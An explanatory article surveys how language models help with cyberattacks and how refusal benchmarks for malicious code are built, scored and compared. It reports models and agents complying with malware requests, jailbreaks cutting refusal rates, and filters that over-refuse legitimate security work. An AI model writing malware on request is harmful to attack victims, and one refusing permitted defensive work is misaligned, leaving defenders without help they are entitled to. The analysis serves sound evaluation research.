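# Dangerous code from language models and their other uses in cyberattacks

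## Malicious code, insecure code and other help with cyberattacks

Large language models are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to answer questions and carry out written requests. Much of that text is computer code, so the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also write software, and many programmers now use them every day. This creates several problems for computer security. A criminal can ask a model for a program that steals passwords, and an honest programmer who asks for an ordinary web page can get one with a security flaw. Criminals can also use models for tasks other than programming, such as writing deceptive emails or picking out the valuable files from thousands they have stolen.

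Researchers study malicious code, insecure code and other help with cyberattacks under loose headings such as "code security", so readers can easily mistake a result about one problem for a result about another. Careful definitions help prevent this.

### Three harms

Malicious code is software written to do harm, such as a program that steals passwords or locks a company's files until the company pays a ransom. Insecure code is software with a legitimate purpose that contains a flaw an attacker could use. Other help with cyberattacks is anything a model does for an attacker besides writing a program, such as explaining a technique, choosing a target, deceiving an employee or sorting stolen data.

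A keylogger is a program that records everything typed on a computer, including passwords, and it can run without the user's knowledge. One person might ask a model for a working keylogger, another might ask the same model how keyloggers work, and a shop owner might ask it for a login page for the shop's website.

If the model writes the keylogger, its answer runs. An explanation doesn't run, and somebody still has to turn it into a program. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, draw the line here: executable code is a weapon ready for use, while security knowledge is information that a human attacker must still apply. A code request, then, asks for a program that someone can run, and a knowledge request asks for harmful security information in words. (The same researchers have since labelled several thousand test prompts this way in *Code as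 a Weapon* (2026).)

Young and Moody criticize most tests for mixing requests to write malware with requests to explain it. A model that writes malware but won't explain it can then get the same refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) as a model that explains malware but won't write it. They also worry that a model that refuses every explanation hinders students and the people who fix flaws, since defenders learn from open discussion of flaws and attacks.

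There is some sign that coding models refuse requests for knowledge more often than matching requests for code, which is the reverse of what they should do. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of the field by Young and Moody (2026), mentions their own test of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all the knowledge requests, but their refusal rates for the matching code requests were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Young and Moody have not published that test, so the range is only tentative evidence.

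The shopkeeper's login page works, but the model has written the administrator's password into the program's text, where anyone who gets hold of the text can read it and the administrator can't change it. Refusing would not have helped, because the request was legitimate. Young and Moody point out in their review that malicious requests and insecure code therefore need separate tests. A refusal test sends malicious requests and records whether the model declines, while a test for insecure code sends ordinary requests and inspects the code that comes back.

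The password flaw is CWE-798 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of flaw that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, created in 2006. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 entries. A related register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), dates from 1999 and lists flaws in particular products. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, it has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability.

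The two lists are easy to mix up, and the difference affects any attempt to count the damage. The shopkeeper's page is an instance of CWE-798 from the moment the model writes it. The flaw gets a CVE record only if somebody finds it and reports it publicly, which will almost certainly never happen for a small shop's website. So a count of CVE records will miss most flaws of this sort. A count of CWE matches can be too high, because MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, and those circumstances may not arise.

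### Why a model can do each

In the largest stage of training, a language model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text, including public code and public writing about security. Security is an unusually open field, in which researchers publish the flaws they find, demonstrations that the flaws are real, and analyses of captured malware so that others can defend themselves. A model that has learned from this material how to detect a keylogger has also learned what a keylogger does. Plenty of legitimate software also responds to keys, saves files and sends data over a network, as a keylogger does. *Hacking with AI*, a report by Hamin and Scott (2024) for the Atlantic Council think tank, notes that the outputs hackers want often closely resemble those other users want.

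Public code also contains its authors' mistakes. According to MITRE's guide to CWE, developers with vastly different habits can all introduce the same common weaknesses. Models learn from this code, in which insecure lines are rarely labeled.

After that, developers train the model to give answers that people find helpful. Like most requests, the shopkeeper's doesn't mention security, and a page that lets the right people in looks like a complete answer. If the scoring checks only whether the page works, a safe page and an unsafe one get the same score. A model that can describe the safe way to do something won't necessarily use it when nobody asks.

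Models learn to refuse through further training, which leaves the underlying ability in place and teaches them when to withhold it. A model therefore has to recognise a bad request from its wording, and this can fail badly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same electrical specifications for setting off a firework material at a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like a dry engineering exercise, but refused the one that asked more bluntly how to light the material. The requests differed only in their signs of intent, which the model had been trained to react to.

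### The stages of an attack

To steal from someone with a keylogger, an attacker also has to get it onto a machine, collect what it records and use the passwords. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave, is the usual way to classify these steps. It distinguishes tactics, which are the attacker's aims, from techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The October version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on ordinary organisations.

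A gang that wants to rob an accounting firm starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works there, who reports to whom and what software the firm runs. A model helps with this research much as it helps any office worker, by reading and summarising. Next comes resource development, in which the gang sets up servers and email accounts and gets its tools. If it needs a new keylogger, it can write one at this stage, or just as well buy or download one.

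Initial access means getting into the firm's network. Language alone can be enough, since an email may persuade a bookkeeper to type a password into a fake page. This is called phishing, and Hamin and Scott cite IBM figures from 2023 that rank it as the most common way in. The gang can also use a flaw in the firm's software. If the firm has a login page like the shopkeeper's, with a password written in the program text, a model has already helped the gang without being asked to.

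Once inside, the gang runs its malicious code (execution), makes sure it keeps its access (persistence) and tries to get higher permissions (privilege escalation). It hides its activity (stealth) and tries to break the security tools that might reveal it (defense impairment). The gang uses code for much of this, although much of that code already exists and a stolen password can make some of it unnecessary.

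The gang uses the keylogger for credential access, the theft of account names and passwords. With these, it works out what is on the network (discovery) and spreads from one machine to the next (lateral movement). Much of this is reading and deciding, such as working out whose account it has or which server holds the tax records. During collection the gang gathers the data it wants, and a model that can sort thousands of documents saves days of tedious work. Command and control is the traffic between the gang and the machines it has taken over, and exfiltration is the theft of the data. The last stage is impact, where the gang manipulates, interrupts or destroys something. Here it needs code to lock the firm's files and language to write the ransom note and negotiate.

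Going through the list this way, new malicious code is indispensable at rather few points, and a model that refused every code request would still have plenty to offer the gang. Hamin and Scott's own breakdown points the same way. They list six kinds of help that generative AI can give a hacker: writing text, analysing text, writing code, analysing code, making images or recordings, and giving instructions. Only one of the six has to end in a program. (Their verdicts on how well models did each job date from February 2024, and models have moved far beyond them. The breakdown itself has aged better.)

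Comparisons between studies need to account for changes in the ATT&CK catalogue. Older work counts 14 tactics because MITRE didn't split Defense Evasion into stealth and defense impairment until April 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, raises a bigger problem. ATT&CK records which moves an attacker makes, but when the study was written in June, it had no entry for an AI agent (a model set up to run commands and use tools over many steps) that chains the moves together without a person in between. Two attackers with the same list of techniques can therefore be very different. MITRE's October release added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

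### Dual use

Suppose the request for a keylogger comes from a penetration tester, whom a bank pays to break into its systems before a criminal does. The tester wants to see whether the bank's defences detect the program. A criminal then sends the same request, word for word.

The tester and the criminal send the model the same text. Only the tester has a contract and the bank's permission, but neither is in the text. The tester could mention them, but so could the criminal. Such requests are dual use, meaning that they serve defenders and attackers alike, so blocking one use also blocks the other. In security, dual use is closer to the rule than the exception, and it isn't confined to code. Hamin and Scott observe that a list of a company's employees is useful to a hacker and also to a journalist or a financial analyst, and that a good phishing email may differ from a marketing email only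 in what its sender intends.

As Yuan and colleagues describe, a developer who relies on refusal must therefore either refuse security testers or help criminals. They admit that even sorting prompts by intent is partly subjective. Their example is "exploit this buffer overflow", which refers to a common memory flaw and could come from a student doing homework.

Their solution is to judge the answer instead of the person. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product, *h* × *s*. A seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. The model therefore does best by helping as far as the rules allow, for instance by giving general guidance instead of working detail. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in this respect and graded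 both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones.

Keeping an answer general doesn't reliably make it safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. It counted a model as safe on a task only if the model answered all three versions safely. Models with similar average safety scored differently on this stricter measure. GPT-5.4, for example, was about level with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on average but clearly ahead of it on consistency. High-level answers to the ambiguous version were often unsafe even without step-by-step detail, because they still revealed mechanisms and weak points. Answers that first turned the request into a safer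 task, and then helped with that, did much better.

Models were less consistently safe when asked to explain how something works than when asked for plans and procedures. This result should be given somewhat less weight because cybersecurity was only one of seven areas in the test, and the only grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the twenty models tested. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that words are less dangerous, and not to treat every request for knowledge as harmless.

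The other solution is to find out who is asking. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme so that defenders can continue theirs. This helps establish the requester's identity, which the text of a request leaves out, but it also requires honest testers to prove who they are.

### Four questions

The questions about code like the shopkeeper's page are fairly simple: how often does it contain a flaw, and could an attacker use that flaw? Researchers scan the program's text for known types of flaw (static analysis), or run the program and try a known attack on it (an exploit-based test). Help for attackers is less clear-cut, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people answering different questions.

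Refusal tests measure whether a model will help with harmful requests. A researcher sends the model a fixed set of these requests and counts how many it declines. The count doesn't show whether a keylogger the model agreed to write would run.

The evidence on whether a model can help with a cyberattack comes from tests of ability, in which the model tries to find a flaw or break into a practice system. Whether it can help is independent of whether it will, since a very capable model might refuse everything and a weak one might comply with every request but produce useless output.

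It is harder to establish whether the help makes a difference. Criminals had search engines, ready-made tools and one another long before they had chatbots, so the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Hamin and Scott made a small comparison in June 2023, in which four people played practice hacking games, using ChatGPT on some levels and Google Search on others. The study is too small and its model too old to settle anything about today's models, but a search engine was the right baseline. The effect of uplift also depends on who gets it. A model that turns beginners into passable hackers leads to more attacks, while one that improves a government's best hackers leads to worse attacks. A model may have only one of these effects.

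Records of real use come mostly from AI companies and from investigations of particular attacks. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. So the criminals Anthropic caught did want code, whatever other help the model could have given them. The figures cover only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and they leave out accounts that nobody noticed or that used another company's model.

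Evidence that someone used a model also doesn't show that the model made a difference. Someone who had Claude write a keylogger might otherwise have downloaded one the same evening. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers made "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deception and malware development in late 2025, which is a claim about uplift based on observations of use. The claim may well be true, since these tools make honest programmers faster and there is no obvious reason attackers would be different. But measuring the gain would require knowing how long the same work takes the same people without the model.

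## Tests of whether models refuse to write malicious code

If a model refuses to write a keylogger, the person who asked doesn't get one from it, even if the model could have written a good one. Refusal tests use hundreds or thousands of malicious requests because a model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, so a single request reveals little about how often the model refuses.

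Young and Moody reviewed the field in May 2026 and found thirteen public collections of requests for malicious code. They compared their designs but chose not to average the results, because the tests differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

### How a refusal test works

Researchers first build a prompt corpus, a fixed set of requests given to every model in the test. The thirteen corpora range from 100 prompts to 12,662. JailbreakBench (2024), the smallest, covers all kinds of misbehaviour, and only about ten of its 100 prompts concern malware or hacking. For CySecBench (2025), the largest, Wahréus and colleagues had language models turn 657 terms about cyberattacks into 12,662 prompts. That is about nineteen prompts per term, so many are probably variations on one another.

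Ning and colleagues based the 406 prompts of MCGTest (2024) on real malware. They collected 129 malicious programs that language models had written and searched 21,959 public repositories of malicious code for more examples.

By Young and Moody's count, ransomware, spyware and phishing each appear in at least seven of the corpora, while attacks on firmware (the software inside devices) or on software suppliers appear in very few. A model could therefore do well on most of these tests without being asked to help with a firmware or supplier attack.

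Next, the researcher sends the prompts and collects the answers. In ten of the thirteen corpora, each prompt is one message, which the model answers once. MOCHA (2025) also tests longer conversations. RedCode (2024) and JAWS-Bench (2025) test agents, which can write a program, run it, read the error message, and try again.

It can be hard to tell whether a model refused. A model may warn the user at length and then write the requested keylogger anyway, or write all of it except the part that records the keys. People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that labels another model's answers. Judges make mistakes too. For MalwareBench (2025), Li and colleagues had three experts label 300 answers and compared several judges' labels with theirs. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, and two other models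 agreed less than 70% of the time. Many of GPT-4o's errors were about degree. It matched the experts about 90% of the time on the simpler question of whether an answer fell in the upper or lower half of the quality scale.

Even when a model doesn't refuse, its answer may be harmless because it is off-topic or useless. The MalwareBench scale therefore has four levels, from irrelevant text to a complete malicious program. RedCode's scoring relies partly on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs.

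Last, the researcher can run the code on an isolated computer, though few do. JAWS-Bench checks, in order, whether the agent complied, whether the result is an attack, whether it is valid code, and whether it runs. Young and Moody found no other corpus with all four checks.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Chen and colleagues built RMCBench (2024) to measure how well models resist requests for malicious code, and Young and Moody call it the first test designed for that purpose. It has 473 prompts in eleven categories, such as viruses, worms and ransomware. Some prompts describe the program in words and others include existing code. The eleven models tested refused 28.71% of the prompts overall. They refused 40.36% of the prompts that describe the program in words and 11.52% of those that include code.

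MalwareBench tests how often models refuse to write malicious code with and without jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Li and colleagues wrote 320 requests covering 29 kinds of harmful function and sent them to 29 models, which refused 60.93% of them on average. They then applied eleven known jailbreaks to each request, producing 3,520 prompts. The refusal rate fell by about a third, to 39.92%, although the requested programs were the same.

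This drop is better evidence than either of the two averages. The same models faced the same 320 requests both times, so the jailbreaks are the obvious explanation. The averages depend on which models Li and colleagues included. Their 29 models ranged from 350 million to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and some, such as CodeGen, were tools for completing code rather than assistants with rules about what to refuse. Replacing a few of these with chatbots that had stronger safeguards would have raised the average refusal rate.

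The results for agents are worse. For RedCode, Guo and colleagues tested agents built on 19 models and found that they refused risky operating system operations more often than flawed code. More capable models, such as GPT-4, also wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore pose quite different risks, because an attacker gets more useful code from the more capable one when it fails to refuse.

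In JAWS-Bench, Saha and colleagues found that turning a model into an agent multiplied the success rate of attacks by about 1.6. Agents built on seven models accepted 61% of malicious requests on average when given only the request. When the agents worked with existing files, about 71% to 75% of attacks succeeded.

The requests in the first of these JAWS-Bench settings came from RMCBench, which allows a rough comparison over time. The agents accepted 61% of them and so refused about 39%, almost the same share that RMCBench's older models had refused when requests were made in words. This is weak evidence about whether a year of safety work had helped, because Saha and colleagues used different models and only some of the RMCBench prompts, and the move from chat to agents may have cancelled out an improvement in the models themselves.

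### Models released in 2026

These numbers all come from older models. Developers now run similar tests before releasing a model and publish the results with it in a long document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers malicious requests to coding agents. Mythos 5.1 refused them about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with harmless and dual-use security work.

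That comparison is with the company's own earlier models, on its own test, and those models differ from one another. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6. It also refused more legitimate requests. On safety tests for coding and computer use, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between its Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview models.

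Newer models are sometimes less strict than older ones. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests of all kinds, not only those about code, somewhat worse than recent Claude models. It was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to go along with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. This makes it more useful to both legitimate penetration testers and criminals.

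In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), a study from outside the company, four Claude and Gemini models also refused nearly all the harmful requests that researchers made directly in chat. That is far above the 28.71% refusal rate in RMCBench. Some of the difference is probably progress, but the prompts and the setting were also different.

A refusal rate for a model also isn't a refusal rate for the product that people use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, adds filters that block risky cybersecurity work. Anthropic ran its coding-agent test on Mythos 5.1, without those filters, so a member of the public who asked for a keylogger would have had to get past both the model's training and the filters. (The same goes for their successors, which came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that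 they too differ only in their safeguards.)

Filters can push refusal scores very high. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks when nobody tried to evade them. But a filter that blocked every mention of security would also score 100%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Questions in such tests are presumably legitimate, so the perfect score came with many refusals of legitimate requests.

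Tests that measure how often models refuse malicious requests should also measure the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines because they resemble harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that models refused defenders' legitimate requests 2.72 times as often when the requests contained security-sensitive terms. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more easily triggered than Opus 5's.

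### Why the scores can't be compared

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested several leading models on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, and the models with safety training refused nearly all of the unmodified prompts. A year later, RMCBench reported an average refusal rate of 28.71%. Models had almost certainly not become that much worse in a year, but the two benchmarks use different kinds of prompts. AdvBench covers many kinds of harm, including fraud and disinformation, and only about a quarter of its prompts ask for code, while all of RMCBench's do.

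The effect of the mix is easy to work out. Suppose a model refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests. On a corpus with equal numbers of each it scores

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

If nine in ten prompts are code requests, the same model scores

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5%.

The model hasn't changed, but its score has dropped by 22 points. A mixed corpus can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model that refuses 60% of both kinds of request scores 60% on any mix, so it looks worse than the first on the evenly split corpus and better on the other. For someone worried about working malware, the second model is better in either case because it refuses more of the code requests.

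Young and Moody gathered 6,675 prompts from eight real corpora for *Code as a Weapon* to see how much the corpora differ in this way. Five language models from five companies labelled each prompt as a code request or a knowledge request, and each prompt was assigned the label that at least three models chose. This produced 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests, with four prompts undecided. The table applies these counts to the two imaginary models.

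| Corpus | Code requests | Knowledge requests | Model refusing 40% of code and 95% of knowledge requests | Model refusing 60% of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 81.9% | 60% |
| CySecBench (a selection) | 702 | 1,118 | 73.8% | 60% |
| The whole bank | 4,748 | 1,923 | 55.9% | 60% |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 40% | 60% |

The first model's score doubles between RMCBench and AdvBench. The mix can change a model's score by no more than the gap between its two refusal rates. In Young and Moody's test of thirteen coding models, which they had not published by December 2026, that gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points. When the gap is 71.8 points, the choice of corpus can matter more than the choice of model.

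Separating requests for code from other prompts doesn't make refusal rates fully comparable. RMCBench and MalwareBench both contain only requests for code, yet without any jailbreak, models refused an average of 28.71% of requests in RMCBench and 60.93% in MalwareBench. The difference must come from the models, the particular requests or the judging, but the published averages aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

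These tests also become harder to interpret as they age, because nearly all the corpora are freely available and developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Such training can have a large effect. Wahed and colleagues, who made MOCHA, trained models on prompts like those in their test, and Young and Moody report that refusals rose by up to 36% on MOCHA and by up to 32.4% on other tests. The rise on other tests suggests that the models learned something general. Still, if a 2026 model did very well on RMCBench, it would be hard to know whether it had learned to recognise malicious requests or had simply seen the 473 in that test.

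### What the labels in the bank mean

Researchers can now use the bank to report separate refusal rates for code and knowledge, which is an improvement. But the five judges decided only whether each prompt was a request for code or for knowledge, not whether it was malicious, and that matters for many of the prompts.

Of the 4,748 code requests, 971 come from Scam2Prompt, a corpus of innocent requests that can lead models to write code containing links to scam websites. Refusing an innocent request is usually a mistake, so a model that behaved perfectly, answering those 971 safely and refusing all the others, would have a refusal rate of only about 80%. Another 1,993 code requests, or 42%, come from a single corpus, ASTRA, so an overall score depends heavily on how a model handles ASTRA and much less on how it handles smaller sources, such as the 160 prompts from RedCode. Anyone who uses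 the bank should therefore report results for each source separately.

Some prompts could also be read as asking for either code or knowledge. One asked the model to develop a method of hiding what a program does, which three judges took as a request for an explanation and two as a request for code. Such splits are fairly rare, since all five judges agreed on 77% of the prompts and at least four agreed on 95%. The bank includes each judge's vote, so researchers can leave out the disputed prompts.

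### Agreement between judges

No person labelled the prompts, so there is no answer key to check the judges against. Young and Moody instead measure how well the judges agree with one another. Simple agreement is too generous a measure, since two judges who guessed at random would sometimes agree. Statisticians correct for this with a number called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

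Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. In the bank, two judges picked at random agreed on a prompt 90.4% of the time. Given how often the judges used each label, they would agree by chance about 58.8% of the time. Kappa is therefore about (0.904 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or 0.767, which by the usual convention counts as "substantial" agreement.

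Kappa can mislead badly when nearly all the prompts are of one kind. Imagine two judges who label 1,000 prompts. Each marks ten as knowledge requests and the other 990 as code requests, but they pick different tens. They disagree on twenty prompts and agree on 980, which is 98%. Since each of them says "code" 99% of the time, their chance agreement is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. The two judges agree on 98% of the prompts, which is slightly less than the agreement expected by chance.

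This result makes some sense, because the judges never agreed on which prompts were knowledge requests, so there is no evidence that they can identify one. But the labels are still useful to a researcher who mainly wants to know whether the other 980 prompts are code requests.

The same thing happens in four of the eight corpora in the bank. All 320 MalwareBench requests were labeled as code requests, and pairs of judges agreed 98.9% of the time, but kappa is −0.006. For RedCode, agreement is 85% and kappa is −0.081. Young and Moody sensibly propose that researchers report plain agreement alongside kappa whenever more than 95% of a corpus has the same label.

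A high kappa can mislead too, because judges can agree on a wrong label. Young and Moody address this mainly by comparing their labels with ones they had collected earlier from a different panel for 3,133 of the prompts. The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of these prompts, and where both reached a decision, kappa between the panels was 0.952. Young and Moody conclude that the difference between code requests and knowledge requests is real and doesn't depend on who is judging.

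This evidence is good but weaker than Young and Moody make it sound. They write that the two panels had no judge in common, but *Code as a Weapon* and their earlier *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* both list Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next as a judge. Another judge, GLM-5.1, is an update of one on the old panel. Both panels also received identical instructions with the same eight worked examples. The match between them therefore shows that different models can follow these instructions consistently, but not that security experts would label the prompts the same way. Young and Moody plan to have people label between 100 and 300 of the prompts, which would be a much better test.

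Human ratings wouldn't be a perfect standard either. Young and Moody cite a study by Movva and colleagues on judging whether conversations are safe, in which GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.51 for the typical human rater.

These kappas all measure agreement on labels for requests, but a refusal rate depends on labels for answers, where the gap is bigger. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen corpora came with a measure of agreement between independent judges on whether the models had refused. The choice of judge could matter a great deal. Young and Moody mention a study of a different question, how faithfully models describe their own reasoning, in which three ways of classifying the same outputs gave rates up to 30.6 percentage points apart. If refusal labels were anywhere near that unstable, many of the published differences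 between models could be due to the choice of judge.

### Whether compliance does any harm

One could object that it matters little whether a model writes a keylogger, because a broken one does no harm and a working one adds nothing to what people can already download for free.

The tests that ran the code give some support to the first half of this objection. The JAWS-Bench agents agreed to 61% of the requests, but only 27% resulted in a program that ran from start to finish. If both figures are shares of all requests, the number of accepted requests is more than double the number that produced a working program.

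But 27% is still more than a quarter of the requests, and an attacker who gets a broken program can ask again. In the hardest JAWS-Bench setting, where the agent worked across several files, 32% of the outputs were attack code ready for immediate use. Someone who can program may also need only a few minutes to fix broken code. These agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and RedCode found that stronger models write more effective harmful software. This suggests that failures will become rarer as models improve, which would weaken this half of the objection.

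A program that runs in a test may not work on a victim's computer. A keylogger can run perfectly on a researcher's isolated machine and fail on an office laptop where security software detects it immediately. If many antivirus programs flag a file in RedCode's VirusTotal check, that is good evidence that the model wrote something malicious, but also that ordinary defences would catch it. The most dangerous program a model could write might be one that VirusTotal missed, and it would therefore get a low score.

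Most of the MCGTest prompts came from malicious code in public repositories, so something similar to each of those programs was already online. Refusing such a request does little to stop a person who knows where to look. But a model can also adapt a program to a particular target, explain how to use it and repair it when it fails, which a download can't do. Antivirus companies have also had time to study the public copies. These advantages of using a model are probably real, but refusal tests can't confirm them because they don't measure uplift.

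Attackers can also try several models. In MOCHA's tests, as Young and Moody report them, average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% for closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% for open ones, which anyone can download. When a company trains its model to refuse more, attackers can switch to the next best model, and how much this hinders them depends on how much weaker that model is. An average over many models, such as RMCBench's 28.71%, is therefore a poor measure of how well refusals protect the public. The lowest refusal rate among the most capable models would be a better one.

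## Tests of whether models refuse other help with cyberattacks

A model that refuses to write a keylogger may still help a gang steal from an accounting firm in other ways. Testing for that help is harder than testing for malicious code, because many of the requests look innocent on their own.

### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval, a family of benchmarks from Meta, which makes the Llama models, has the longest-running tests. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced one test for insecure code and another for help with attacks. The attack test has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK. Young and Moody list the ten as reconnaissance, discovery, execution, privilege escalation, persistence, evasion, lateral movement, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Initial access, credential access and impact are missing, so no category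 covers phishing emails, password theft or ransom demands.

Security professionals wrote sentence fragments that said who was asking, framed the request, or named an attack technique. Bhatt and colleagues joined these in every combination to make the prompts, then had a Llama model rewrite them to make them more varied. Some fragments present the user as a researcher or security tester, and some ask for a harmless version of the attack, so a model may have been right to help with prompts that included them.

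Each model answers each prompt three times. A simple program first looks for phrases typical of refusals. If it finds none, one language model explains what the answer would mean for an attack, and a second decides whether the answer is malicious help. An answer counts as help if it is relevant and contributes significantly to the task, whether through code or guidance, so the final score doesn't distinguish a working script from good advice.

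The seven models in the first study helped with 52% of the requests on average. They refused most often for requests about hiding on a computer or running code on it, and least often for requests about reconnaissance or discovery. Models specialised in programming helped more than general ones.

Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand. Of the answers that their method had marked as helpful to an attacker, 94% really were, and the method caught 84% of all the helpful ones. If those rates hold for the whole test, the true share of helpful answers was about

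0.52 × 0.94 / 0.84 = 58%.

So the scoring errors probably made the models look a little safer than they were.

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompts to newer models and found that average compliance had dropped to 28%. The gap between the most and least refused categories had also shrunk from 34 percentage points to 10. They take this as a sign that the industry had begun to address the problem. That is plausible, but the two averages cover different sets of models.

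The second version also added tests of three other risks. One tests whether hidden or contradictory instructions can make a model break its rules, and another tests whether models can exploit flaws in small programs. The third has 500 prompts that ask a model to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets it run the programs it writes. Models complied with 13% to 47% of these prompts. The second version also added harmless requests that look suspicious, to measure how often models refuse them by mistake.

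*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) shifted the emphasis towards what models can do and added a phishing simulation, a test of attacks without human help and a study with volunteers. In the phishing simulation, one language model plays a victim with an invented job, interests and background, and the model under test tries to win the victim's trust and then get them to install malware or reveal secrets. Four people rated a sample of the attempts from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53.

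Wan and colleagues deliberately used versions of Llama 3 without safety training, so the phishing scores aren't evidence about refusal. The simulated victims may be easier or harder to fool than real people. Wan and colleagues also ran the 2023 attack-help prompts, and models still tended to refuse help with privilege escalation and to give more help with network reconnaissance.

Meta's fourth version adds tests of defensive work, such as repairing flaws and analysing malware. As Young and Moody point out, the first three versions added tests without replacing the old ones. This makes it easy to compare models over time, but it also means that developers have been able to train since 2023 on the prompts that ask for help with attacks.

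### Cyberattacks in general safety benchmarks

Many models are never given a dedicated cybersecurity test, and the only evidence about them comes from general safety benchmarks, which also cover weapons, harassment, fraud and other topics. These benchmarks differ in how much they focus on cyberattacks and in what they count as a failure.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) included a category for cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion in *HarmBench*. They removed or changed requests that people might plausibly make for good reasons, such as a request for an encryption program, which can protect files but can also lock a victim's. Nearly everyone would want a model to refuse the remaining requests, so the scores are easy to interpret. But the test leaves out the hard case of the penetration tester's request.

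HarmBench also includes requests that come with background material, because much of what other benchmarks ask for is already online. In ten minutes of searching Google, one member of the team could find the answers to half of a sample from AdvBench but to none of a sample of these more specific requests. A model that answers one of the more specific requests is therefore more likely to give an attacker something new.

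*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts harmful requests into 44 categories, including system intrusion, with ten requests for each. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes 314 specific risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has no separate cyber category. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks that need several steps and tools.

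| Benchmark | Where cyberattacks belong | Share of the benchmark | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion | 67 of the 300 text items not about copyright | Attempting the task, even if the result is wrong |
| SORRY-Bench | System intrusion | 10 of 440 items | Giving substantial help, even with a warning attached |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Security risks, divided into confidentiality, integrity and availability | 3 of 45 categories | Helping, with half credit for unclear answers |
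| AILuminate | Non-violent crimes | Part of 1 of 12 categories | Breaking the rules for that category |
| AgentHarm | Cybercrime | 1 of 11 categories | Completing steps of the task |

All five tests use a language model for some or all of the grading, and none scores code requests separately from requests for other help. HarmBench counts attempts, so a broken keylogger counts as much as a working one, and the score measures only willingness. An agent can do well on AgentHarm either by refusing the tasks or by lacking the skill to finish them.

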